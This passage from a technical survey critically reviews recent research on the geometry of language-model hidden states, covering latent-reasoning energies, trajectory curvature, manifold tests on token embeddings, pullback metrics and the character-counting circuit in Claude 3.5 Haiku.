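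The logic results are more informative. The system had to assign true or false to five variables to satisfy a set of clauses. Each clause had three conditions and was satisfied if at least one of them held. The energy fell steadily during descent, as intended, but the score, which Johansson defines as the share of clauses satisfied, dropped from about 95% without descent to about 56% with it. Random guesses satisfy 87.5% of such clauses on average, so by that definition descent made the answers worse than guessing.

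Johansson attributes most of the damage to the decoder, which had learned to decode the encoder's vectors but not the ones that descent produced. The energy had also learned to recognize plausible paths without any signal about whether the decoded answer was right. In the Energy-Based Reasoner, by contrast, training measured the error of answers decoded from states that descent had visited, so the correctness of the answer shaped the energy. Johansson proposes similar fixes but reports no results for them.

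### An energy trained to fall along the chain

Researchers can also fit an energy to a model that was not designed to descend one. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied language models that reason without writing text, by feeding the last hidden state back in as the next input at each step. They reported that a fitted energy fell at every step in 99.0% of these chains and concluded that the model follows "a structured, contractive descent toward the final answer".

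However, they had trained the energy to fall. The function $H$ assigns a number to each hidden state, and its training loss was

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - (H(x_t) - H(x_{t+1}))\}$$

averaged over the steps. This penalizes $H$ whenever it fails to drop by at least $\gamma$ from one state to the next, so the 99.0% measures how well the fitting worked.

Such a fit can succeed even if the states are random. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear function can take any values we like at almost any set of 4,097 points. Since 500 chains of eight random vectors contain only 4,000 points, a linear function could decrease along every chain. Testing $H$ on new problems would rule out this kind of overfitting. But transformers normally encode each state's position in the chain, so $H$ could still succeed by decreasing with position, as such a function would for any process.

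A useful control would be to apply one scrambled order to every chain, train a second energy to fall in that order, and test both energies on new problems. If the second does as well as the first, the energies reflect only position in the chain. The main text reports no such control. Even if the energy trained on the true order did better, the reason might only be that the states drift gradually as the chain proceeds. Connecting the energy with reasoning would also require it to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at the same position, as the Energy-Based Reasoner's energy does.

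As further evidence, Chang and colleagues report that moving the hidden states slightly downhill on $H$ improved accuracy in all 24 of their comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. But four other adjustments that did not use $H$ gave similar gains, between 0.4 and 1.8 points, so the benefit may not depend on the energy. A fair comparison would move the states by the same amount along an energy fitted to the scrambled order.

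In their own results, deleting all the hidden reasoning steps changed only 10.7% of the answers, which also raises doubt about how much the chain matters. Even if the energy does measure progress towards an answer, the model could usually reach the same answer without the steps.

### Orbits in a recurrent-depth model

If a network applies the same layers many times, researchers can test for descent without fitting an energy by checking whether the hidden state returns to where it was. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that repeats one block of layers before producing each token. They plotted the hidden states of individual tokens along their main directions of variation. Some settled at a fixed point, some drifted steadily in one direction, and others, including those of some number tokens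 in a mathematics question, traced orbits.

A true orbit would rule out any fixed energy that falls at every repetition. It would also rule out a gradient flow, which cannot cycle under any metric. But the block takes finite steps, and gradient descent with finite steps can cycle, as it does when it bounces between 1 and −1 in the flattened bowl. So we need to know which cycles finite-step gradient descent can produce.

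Let $s_k$ be the step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$. In gradient descent, $s_k = -\eta\nabla L(x_k)$. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the step gives the change in loss:

$$L(x_{k+1}) - L(x_k) \approx -\frac{1}{2\eta}\, s_k^\top (s_k + s_{k+1})$$

This is exact for a quadratic loss, and accurate when the curvature changes little over a step. Adding up the changes around a closed orbit gives

$$-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_k \|s_k + s_{k+1}\|^2$$

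The loss must return to its starting value, so this sum has to be zero. That requires every step to exactly reverse the one before. Gradient descent can therefore bounce between two points, but it cannot travel smoothly around a loop in many small steps. The same calculation works for any metric that is constant over the loop.

The plotted orbits are not enough to apply this result, because a path that looks closed in two or three directions may keep moving in others, as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. An energy could fall along that hidden movement. Each token's state in the block can also depend on earlier tokens, so their states have to return as well. To settle the question, researchers would need to record the full hidden states of a token and all earlier tokens, and measure how closely they return after each apparent lap.

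## What do the paths of hidden states during step-by-step reasoning show?

Most language models reason by writing, so token position is the relevant measure of time for their reasoning. Several recent studies have fixed a layer, recorded its hidden states in order as the text grows, and measured the shape of the path they form. None of these studies specifies a potential or a metric, so their claims are only about trajectories.

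### From text to a path

Zhou and colleagues feed a model a text that is already divided into steps and, for each step, average the final-layer hidden states of that step's tokens. A ten-step text becomes ten points, $y_1$ to $y_{10}$, in a space of about a thousand or more dimensions. Because of attention, the point for step 6 also depends on steps 1 to 5.

The velocity at a step is the displacement to the next point, $y_{t+1}-y_t$. Menger curvature needs three points in a row. If $u$ and $v$ are the two displacements between them and $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, the curvature is

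$$c = \frac{2\sin\theta}{\|u+v\|}$$

For example, the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ make a right-angled turn. The distance from the first point to the last is $\sqrt2$, so the curvature is about 1.41. Doubling every distance halves the curvature, although the angle stays the same. Zhou and colleagues chose this measure because it depends on distance as well as angle, but that means anything affecting the size of the steps also affects the curvature.

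Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, measures how similar the positions or velocities of two texts are. For curvature, the measure is the correlation between the two texts' lists of values.

### The same logic in different words

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a path reflects the logic of an argument or its subject matter. They had GPT-5 generate 30 abstract templates, each with 8 to 16 steps in symbolic logic, and then rewrite each template for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This produced 2,400 texts. The dataset has 2,430, and the other 30 are presumably the symbolic templates.

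One template contains the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C" and the premise A, from which B and then C follow. In the weather version, moisture converges over a city, so thunderclouds develop, so heavy rain falls. In the finance version, a firm's earnings comfortably cover its interest payments, so it can meet its obligations, so the bank approves a loan.

The researchers ran the texts through six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The averages for Qwen3 0.6B were:

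| Measure | Same template | Same topic | Same language | Same template, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position depends mostly on language, while velocity and curvature are most similar between texts built on the same template. The other models gave similar results, with same-template figures of 0.15 to 0.19 for velocity and 0.46 to 0.58 for curvature. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs the velocity of the path. They also think the results challenge the "stochastic parrot" view that language models reproduce the surface of text without understanding it.

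Part of this pattern follows from subtraction. Suppose each position is the sum of a vector $a$, fixed by the topic and language, and a vector $b_t$ that depends on the step:

$$y_t = a + b_t, \qquad y_{t+1}-y_t = b_{t+1}-b_t$$

Topic and language stay the same throughout a text, so $a$ can dominate comparisons of position but cancels out of the velocity, leaving only what changes from step to step. The experiment shows that corresponding steps of a template have something in common across topics and languages, but logic is only one possible explanation.

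Wording may also explain why paths from one template resemble each other. In the sample texts that Zhou and colleagues print, each derived step cites the steps it follows from. Step 6 of their example cites steps 1 and 5 by number, in square brackets, in both the weather and finance versions and in both English and German. Templates with a different structure cite other numbers at other steps. These citations alone could produce the resemblance, even if the model did not follow the argument.

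Sentence length could contribute to the curvature result. Each point is an average over a step's tokens, and an average over six tokens varies more than an average over twenty-five. Points for short steps therefore tend to be further from their neighbours, which changes the curvature at those points. The template largely determines which steps are short, since a fact such as "a cold front is passing the airport" takes fewer words than a rule about every location.

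Shuffling the steps reduced the same-template figures for velocity and curvature to 0.02, so the order matters. But if each text gets its own new order, step 3 of one version may line up with step 7 of another, which would destroy a similarity in wording or length as thoroughly as a similarity in logic. A better control would keep the wording but break the argument, for example by changing "if B then C" to "if C then B". The words and length stay almost the same, but C no longer follows. If the paths of the valid and invalid versions still matched, the similarity would come from the format.

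The effect on velocity is also modest. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the paths of two texts with the same logic usually run in quite different directions.

The six models read the texts but wrote none of them. Zhou and colleagues say that their framework covers understanding, not generation, and that they therefore can't relate the geometry to whether a model answers correctly. Their results describe the path a model's hidden states take as it reads a finished argument, which may differ from the path they would take while it solves a problem.

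### Why a plotted path looks smooth

Zhou and colleagues defend their assumption of a smooth curve with a construction in which each token fades in gradually, so the text grows continuously and the recorded points lie on the resulting curve. They prove that the curve is smooth only between the moments when a token becomes fully present. They add that many other constructions would work, and count this in the assumption's favour.

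Different smooth curves can pass through the same recorded hidden states and have different velocities between them. The data determine only the displacements between states, so I don't think we should read much into the curve. Zhou and colleagues also describe each logical step as the accumulated velocity along the curve, but by the fundamental theorem of calculus, this holds for any smooth curve through the points.

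The visual evidence comes from six answers to one mathematics problem. The speed along each path shows no abrupt jumps, and the paths look like orderly curves when plotted along their first two or three principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. However, a completely random path can look just as orderly.

Consider a random walk that takes each step of length 1 in a new random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles. The inner product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is therefore close to the number of steps they share:

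$$\langle x_s, x_t\rangle \approx \min(s,t)$$

The plot depends only on these inner products, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture. If the walk has $n$ points, their coordinates along the $k$-th principal component are proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{k\pi\,(t-\tfrac12)}{n}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is the angle when $k=1$, the first two coordinates are multiples of $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos 2\alpha$. Since $\cos 2\alpha = 2\cos^2\alpha - 1$, the points lie on a parabola. With ten points, these two components account for about 78% of the variation, so the plot appears to capture most of the path. Plotting the second component against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018, in work on plots of neural network training, that random walks produce such curves.

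The calculation doesn't apply exactly to a plot that pools six answers, but it still makes a smooth arc in such a plot weak evidence of directed motion and a loop weak evidence of a cycle.

Individual tokens give a much rougher path. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, recorded the hidden state of every token while three Qwen2.5 models solved mathematics problems. They counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of a path's variation. A long random walk in a high-dimensional space needs about 12, and this number doesn't grow with the walk's length. The measured averages ranged from 127 to 285. These paths look more like scattered points than a walk, probably because each hidden state depends heavily on its own token, and neighbouring tokens can be very different.

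### Longer answers have different shapes

Scattered points spread over more dimensions as their number grows, so this count is likely to depend on the length of the answer. Masoomi and colleagues used it to measure difficulty. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, easy problems averaged 155 components and hard ones 285. The count separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.96. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)

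Answers to hard problems also tend to be longer. Masoomi and colleagues checked that the gap remained after they excluded answers that hit the limit of 1,200 tokens, but the remaining answers could still differ in length. They also found a similar AUC using only the first fifth of each answer, but that fifth contains more tokens when the answer is longer. Comparing easy and hard problems over the same number of tokens would show how much of the gap is due to length.

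Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied this confounder. They measured directness, the straight-line distance between a path's start and end divided by the path's length. A random walk of $n$ steps of length 1 ends about $\sqrt n$ from its start, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Longer answers can therefore look less direct even if nothing else about them differs.

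The study compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). It estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. To correct for answer length, it fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of length, separately for each model and layer, and used the difference between actual and predicted directness.

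Before the correction, harder programming problems had much less direct paths in the reasoning models, with a median rank correlation of −0.73. After the correction, the sign reversed. The median corrected correlations between difficulty and directness were:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
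| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning training is therefore associated with a clear difference in programming, a small one in mathematics and almost none in satisfiability. The programming result was nearly the same when the researchers corrected with $1/\sqrt n$, the form expected for a random walk, though two other corrections gave less stable values. The result also held for correct and incorrect answers separately. The difference was already visible in the first tenth of the reasoning.

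The cause of this effect remains unclear. Gjølbye and colleagues found that linear probes (simple classifiers or regressions trained on hidden states) predicted difficulty no better from the reasoning models than from the others. Pushing hidden states along the direction associated with difficulty didn't change the geometry in proportion to the push. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the effect was associated with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty in the text, as labelled by three language models. Phi-4-Reasoning, which was trained differently, showed a different pattern.

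Hidden states depend on the text, so the geometry may just reflect how reasoning models write. To test this, researchers could feed a reasoning model's answers to its instruction-tuned counterpart and measure the paths again. If the two models' paths no longer differed, the original difference would have come from the text.

### Where a model is in its answer

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured hidden states at points that are easier to compare between answers. They gave three versions of Llama 3.1 8B problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and prompted them to begin each step of a solution with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They recorded the hidden state just before each marker and just before the final answer.

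Linear probes could predict which step came next. They identified step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, probably because the token before it comes at the end of the prompt and is much the same for every question. For step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58% and 77%, depending on the model, and exceeded 90% only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version of the model mostly worked on the others, including the base model, which had no instruction or reasoning training. The regions therefore exist before reasoning training, which mainly made it possible to detect at earlier layers that the final answer was approaching.

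Sun and colleagues interpret the regions as a record of progress through the reasoning. The regions could simply reflect the step labels, since a model about to write "Step 5" must represent the number 5 somewhere in its hidden state. To test this simpler explanation, they applied the same probes to answers written without a prescribed format. Probes on the best layers still scored 83% to 93%, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels, and results were similar for answers that used no step markers.

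That makes the marker an incomplete explanation, but later steps also appear further into the text, and hidden states can encode position. Probing answers with unusually long or short steps would help to separate progress in the argument from position in the text.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths at first and differ more near the end. In the instruction-tuned model, the average distance from step 1 to step 2 was 170 for both. Between the last step and the final answer, it was 115 for correct solutions and 102 for incorrect ones. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states from the end of the solution, and it predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.85 at the best layer. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and features based on the model's next-token probabilities gave 0.77. The AUC was still 0.85 after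 they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so length explains little of the classifier's accuracy.

However, the path adds little to the information in its end point, although Sun and colleagues argue that correctness shows in both. The hidden state just before the final answer predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.81, averaged over layers, and adding the last displacement raised it only to 0.83. By then the model has also written out its reasoning, which often includes the answer. Features from the first two or three steps gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.63.

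The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general-knowledge questions. Even on GSM8K, it fell to 0.60 when answers were written without the prescribed format, so the classifier seems to depend heavily on that format.

Masoomi and colleagues report predicting correctness much earlier in an answer. They used 86 questions, 43 each from the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark, and generated three answers to each. Their classifier used the average position, the spread, the first and last hidden states, and the average velocity and speed from the first fifth of an answer. It predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Using the first 64 tokens of every answer instead gave AUCs of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, so the result doesn't depend on knowing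 the answer's length in advance.

But the questions were either very easy or very hard, and a classifier could do well just by telling which. The reported accuracies are enough to calculate how well the difficulty label alone would predict correctness:

| Model | AUC from the first fifth of the path | AUC from the easy/hard label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.84 |
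| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The label does better than the path for the middle model and somewhat worse for the other two. So the path may contain some information beyond difficulty, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

Masoomi and colleagues hope that such predictions could help choose between several attempts at the same question. The predictions would then have to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones when the difficulty is the same. Their data can't reliably show whether the predictions do this, because for most questions all three attempts were right or all three were wrong.

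### Steering the path

Interventions are a stronger test than prediction because they can show whether changing the hidden states changes the outcome. Sun and colleagues averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step to obtain an "ideal" path. When a new solution strayed too far from this path, they adjusted its hidden state to bring it closer.

Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems. It hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65, so the gains may come from only a few problems. Testing nudges of the same size in random directions would help show whether the gains depend on the ideal path or whether any disturbance gives the model another chance to reach the right answer.

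They also found a direction that controls solution length. Moving hidden states towards the region just before the final answer made solutions shorter, and moving them away made solutions longer. Small shifts changed accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while large ones made the model repeat itself in loops. This is fairly good causal evidence that the direction affects when the model stops, but it concerns the position of the hidden states and doesn't require their path to follow a flow.

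Using the correctness classifier to decide when to intervene helped less. Adding "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points, while adding it only to solutions that the classifier flagged lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The best version inserted another step marker and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier had flagged, but it also made 14 correct solutions wrong.

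### Deciding when to think

In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to conversations. They used the path of hidden states to decide when to switch on a model's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before acting. They tested this with two Qwen3 models on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop.

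Liang and colleagues recorded one hidden state per turn and calculated the cosine of the angle between consecutive displacements. Unlike Menger curvature, this measure, which they call "temporal curvature", ignores distance. Failed conversations had lower average cosines than successful ones, which they interpret as more frequent reversals of direction. However, the cosine can be negative without the model reversing its reasoning. If the hidden states at successive turns scatter independently around a common centre, the expected cosine is about −0.5, because each state ends one displacement and starts the next.

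One trigger switched on thinking when this cosine fell below a threshold. Another used the rate at which the hidden states spread out over the conversation. Averaged over the two models and two domains, the results were:

| When the model thinks | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| Spread trigger | 38.1% | 94,800 |
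| Cosine trigger | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| Trained classifier using actions and geometry | 39.7% | 96,400 |

Liang and colleagues report an improvement from 24.1%, for a model that never thinks, to 39.6%, for the better of the two geometric triggers in each setting. Most of the improvement comes from thinking on the first two turns, which both triggers include. The cosine trigger adds 4.5 percentage points to that and saves tokens. That gain may be somewhat optimistic, because the trigger's threshold differs between settings and, in the one sweep they describe, they report the threshold that scored best.

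The spread trigger's score raises doubts about why the method works. In the paper's analysis, hidden states spread out faster in successful conversations than in failed ones. The trigger switches on thinking when the spread grows quickly, so it should favour conversations that are going well, yet it scored almost as high as the cosine trigger.

In one setting, the smaller model in the shop domain, a trigger based on the next action did nearly as well as the cosine trigger. The agent thought whenever a classifier predicted that it would look something up, and it succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% with the cosine trigger. Thinking on some turns may simply work better than thinking on all of them. Liang and colleagues did not include the trigger needed to test this, one that fires equally often but on randomly chosen turns.

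## Do network representations form manifolds, and does their shape matter?

A path of hidden states can run through a set of any shape. Many authors assume that the states a network can produce form a Riemannian manifold. Taken literally, this requires three things:

1. The set has the same number of dimensions around every point. A sheet of paper with a thread glued to its edge fails, because the paper has two dimensions and the thread has one.
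2. The set has no corners or crossings. However far we zoom in on the centre of a figure eight, it looks like an X and never like a line.
3. The metric gives every nonzero displacement a positive length. The Fisher metric on a network's parameters often fails this condition.

The manifold hypothesis is that a set of points looks like a sample from a smooth surface that has few dimensions and doesn't bend too sharply. The limit on bending is needed because a smooth curve that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Mathematicians measure the sharpness by the surface's reach, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

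### Counting a token's neighbours

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the input embedding of every token in the vocabularies of four open language models. An input embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer acts.

Their method counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. If the tokens are spread over a surface with $d$ dimensions, the count grows roughly as $r^d$, so

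$$\log N(r) \approx d\,\log r + \text{constant}$$

Doubling the radius $r$ doubles the count $N$ on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet, so the slope of a plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$ estimates the dimension near that token. On a manifold with enough reach, the slope should stay constant over the radii tested, so a significant change is evidence against the manifold hypothesis.

The researchers also tested the less strict fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows extra dimensions at small scales. On a long ribbon, for example, a small circle contains a two-dimensional patch and a large one contains a nearly one-dimensional strip, so the slope falls from 2 to 1 as the radius grows. The slope can never rise in a fibre bundle, so a significant rise is evidence against the hypothesis.

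| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (small, large radii) | Middle half of dimensions, small radii | Middle half of dimensions, large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 20 to 531 | 8 to 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 throughout | 8 to 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 9 to 220 | 5 to 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 2 to 235 | 2 to 145 |

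The threshold for rejection was a p-value of 0.001, at which chance alone would produce about 50 rejections among 50,000 tokens and 32 among 32,000. Robinson and colleagues say that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing, but if the values they list for individual tokens don't, most of the rejections could be due to chance. Even then, one to three tokens in each model would pass a stricter threshold of 5% divided by the number of tokens, and one genuine singularity (a point where the space isn't smooth) is enough to stop the whole set from being a manifold.

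The spread of dimensions is better evidence. At small radii, a quarter of Mistral's tokens have an estimated dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter have 220 or more. I wouldn't put much trust in the large estimates, because in 389 dimensions (GPT-2's median) widening the radius by 1% multiplies the expected number of neighbors by 48, so the estimate depends on a narrow range of distances. But the errors would have to be enormous for all the tokens to have the same dimension.

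A rejection also has more than one possible cause. Robinson and colleagues point out that a smooth surface with very sharp bends would also fail the test, and that the test can't identify the kind of singularity. They judged the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Uneven density could also cause a rejection, because a token in a sparse region gains many neighbours at once when the radius reaches a dense cluster.

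### Do singularities reach the output?

Robinson and colleagues also proved a theorem about when singularities survive the passage through a transformer. Suppose the embeddings lie inside a manifold of dimension $d$, each embedding has $\ell$ numbers, the context window holds $w$ tokens and we collect $m$ tokens of output. The conditions are

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

Under these conditions, generic transformers (all but exceptional ones) preserve the space of possible inputs in their output, including its singularities. They may stretch or bend the space, but they don't merge any two inputs. The conditions ensure that the output has enough dimensions to hold a copy of the input space.

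With the median dimensions at small radii, the theorem requires 97 output tokens for Mistral and 217 for Pythia, both well within their 4,096-token windows. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens, but its window is 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193, but its window is 4,096, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. With the smaller dimensions estimated at large radii, all four models meet the conditions.

The researchers infer from this that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. I don't think the theorem supports that, because the map it describes is continuous, so a small change in the input still produces a small change in the output, even at a crossing. They leave experiments on the variability of answers to future work.

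They also argue that a longer prompt can't permanently remove the singularities. Their proof uses the lemma that if the product of a manifold and a second space is a manifold, the second space is one too. The lemma holds for smooth surfaces inside ordinary space, which is the case that matters here, but not for topological spaces in general. R. H. Bing gave a counterexample in 1959.

If the embeddings aren't a manifold, they may form a stratified space, which *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI* (Carbone, 2025) describes as a union of smooth pieces of different dimensions that meet at singular points. A sheet of paper with a thread attached is an example. A Riemannian gradient flow could run within each piece, but it would need an extra rule for choosing a branch where the pieces meet.

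All of this concerns only the points in the lookup table at the bottom of the network. The layers act on the whole surrounding space, which is a flat manifold, so the result doesn't undermine the model of attention as motion on a sphere. It also doesn't rule out smooth curves for particular concepts, because a set that isn't a manifold as a whole can still contain smooth curves.

### The pullback metric

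Researchers can also start from inputs that they know form a manifold and ask what a network does to distances on it. Suppose the inputs depend on a few variables, such as two angles, and a hidden layer responds with the vector $z$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to those variables. The pullback metric is

$$G = J^\top J$$

The pullback metric measures a small change in the input by the length of the change it causes in the hidden layer. Once we choose to measure the hidden layer with ordinary Euclidean distance, the network's derivatives determine the metric, so we don't have to choose it to fit a particular motion.

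For example, let the input be a point on a circle at angle $\theta$, and let a single hidden unit compute $z = \tanh(3\sin\theta)$. This unit helps distinguish the upper half of the circle from the lower half. The metric it induces on the circle is $(dz/d\theta)^2$, which is 9 at the boundary $\theta = 0$, 0.22 at 30 degrees and exactly 0 at 90 degrees. The unit stretches the circle near the boundary and compresses it elsewhere. It also folds the circle, since 60 and 120 degrees give the same value of $z$. The metric is zero at the fold, so it isn't Riemannian there.

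Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, found this pattern in trained networks. Each input was a pair of angles, so the set of possible inputs formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The networks had to decide which half of its circle each angle fell in, then combine the two answers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true).

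In the hidden layer, the metric was largest near the boundaries between the halves of each circle, and at the output it was largest where the final answer changed. With AND, for instance, moving the first angle across its boundary changes the answer only if the second angle is in its "true" half, so the output metric is large along only part of that boundary. The networks seem to turn each angle into true or false first and then apply the logical operation.

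Some stretching at the output is inevitable, because a smooth function that climbs from 0 to 1 over a short distance must be steep there. The order of the two stages is more informative, but the task doesn't require that order. A network with one hidden layer mixed the stages together and did about as well on XOR as a network with two.

The researchers also held back part of the torus during training. Only the networks that started from small weights gave the right answers there. They had learned a low-dimensional representation with sharp, regular folds, while the networks that started from large weights had learned an almost flat one with small random bumps. But the starting weights affect both the geometry and the answers, so the comparison can't show that the geometry causes the success. Brandon and colleagues call their work mostly descriptive.

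For a linear network trained on AND, they extended the solution by Saxe and colleagues to find how the metric grows during training. The part that grows gives a displacement $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ of the two angles a squared length proportional to

$$(\cos\theta_1\,\delta_1 + \cos\theta_2\,\delta_2)^2$$

At every point of the torus, some displacement makes this zero. The network has learned to respond only to $\sin\theta_1 + \sin\theta_2$, so any displacement that leaves the sum unchanged has zero length. The full metric stays positive only because of what remains of the random starting weights.

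### Warping over time in recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a single state as its input arrives, so its pullback metric can change over time. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, proved that if the possible inputs form an $m$-dimensional manifold, the network's states occupy at most $m+1$ dimensions, where the extra dimension is time.

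To get the metric, they track how sensitive the state is to each input. If the state follows $dx/dt = f(x, u)$ and $a$ is its derivative with respect to some input variable, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J_f\,a + h$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state and $h$ is the direct effect of the input. Suppose that one unit follows $dx/dt = -x + u_1$ and another follows $dx/dt = -10x + u_2$. Both start with zero sensitivity, and at first both sensitivities grow at the same rate. But the first settles at 1 and the second at 0.1. In the metric, which squares them, the second input ends up with a hundredth of the weight of the first.

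A similar change occurred in a network that received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to report the sign of the signal the cue indicated. Early in a trial, the metric weighted both signals about equally. By the time the network answered, the metric had shrunk along the irrelevant signal and along time, and two of its three eigenvalues had fallen close to zero, so the states nearly formed a curve.

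In another task, the network received two angles in turn, stored them through a delay and output them in order. Its states during the delay lay on a torus, with one direction around it for each angle. When the network output one angle, it compressed the direction that stored the other. The output weights also lined up with whichever angle was due, so compression was only part of how the network retrieved the angles.

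In both tasks, the network discards information by pushing part of the metric towards zero. The closer that part gets to zero, the less the network's states resemble a Riemannian manifold with the original number of dimensions. Pellegrino and Chadwick also caution that networks with different connections can share the same metric, so we can't infer the mechanism from the geometry alone.

### A curve that counts characters

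Better evidence that shape matters comes from experiments that change the hidden states and observe the output. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

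In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters including its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. A linear probe predicts the count from the hidden state with $R^2 = 0.985$. A researcher with only that result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

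The bends are useful because attention compares vectors by their dot product. Suppose a model stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as plain numbers on a line. Their product $ik$ just grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. Now put both on a circle, at angles of $i$ and $k$ degrees, and let an attention head turn the count forward by 5 degrees. The dot product becomes

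$$\cos(k - i - 5)$$

which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

One slow circle gives a very blunt peak. When no characters remain, the cosine has dropped only from 1 to 0.996. On a second circle that turns ten times as fast, the cosine drops to 0.64, but this circle repeats every 36 characters, so the model would also need the slow one. Each circle takes two dimensions, so the count traces a curve that winds through four. This is only a toy example, but it shows why a curve with many bends in a few dimensions might be useful to a model.

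Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude. The query and key matrices of some attention heads, which they call boundary heads, twist the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, at a small offset. The highest cosine similarity between the two curves is about 0.25 in the ordinary hidden states and almost 1 inside one of these heads. A random head in the same layer shows hardly any such structure.

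Several boundary heads with different offsets work together. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the others separate the two. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

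The researchers tested the early curve in two ways. They first removed the directions it occupies from the hidden states, which greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Then they changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average state for the true count and adding the average for another:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

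Changing $c$ changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the swap was made only within the six dimensions. Changing the later estimate of characters remaining also controlled the prediction. The removal experiment shows that the model uses these directions. The swap also shows that when the state is moved to a chosen position on the curve, the model behaves as if the line had the matching length.

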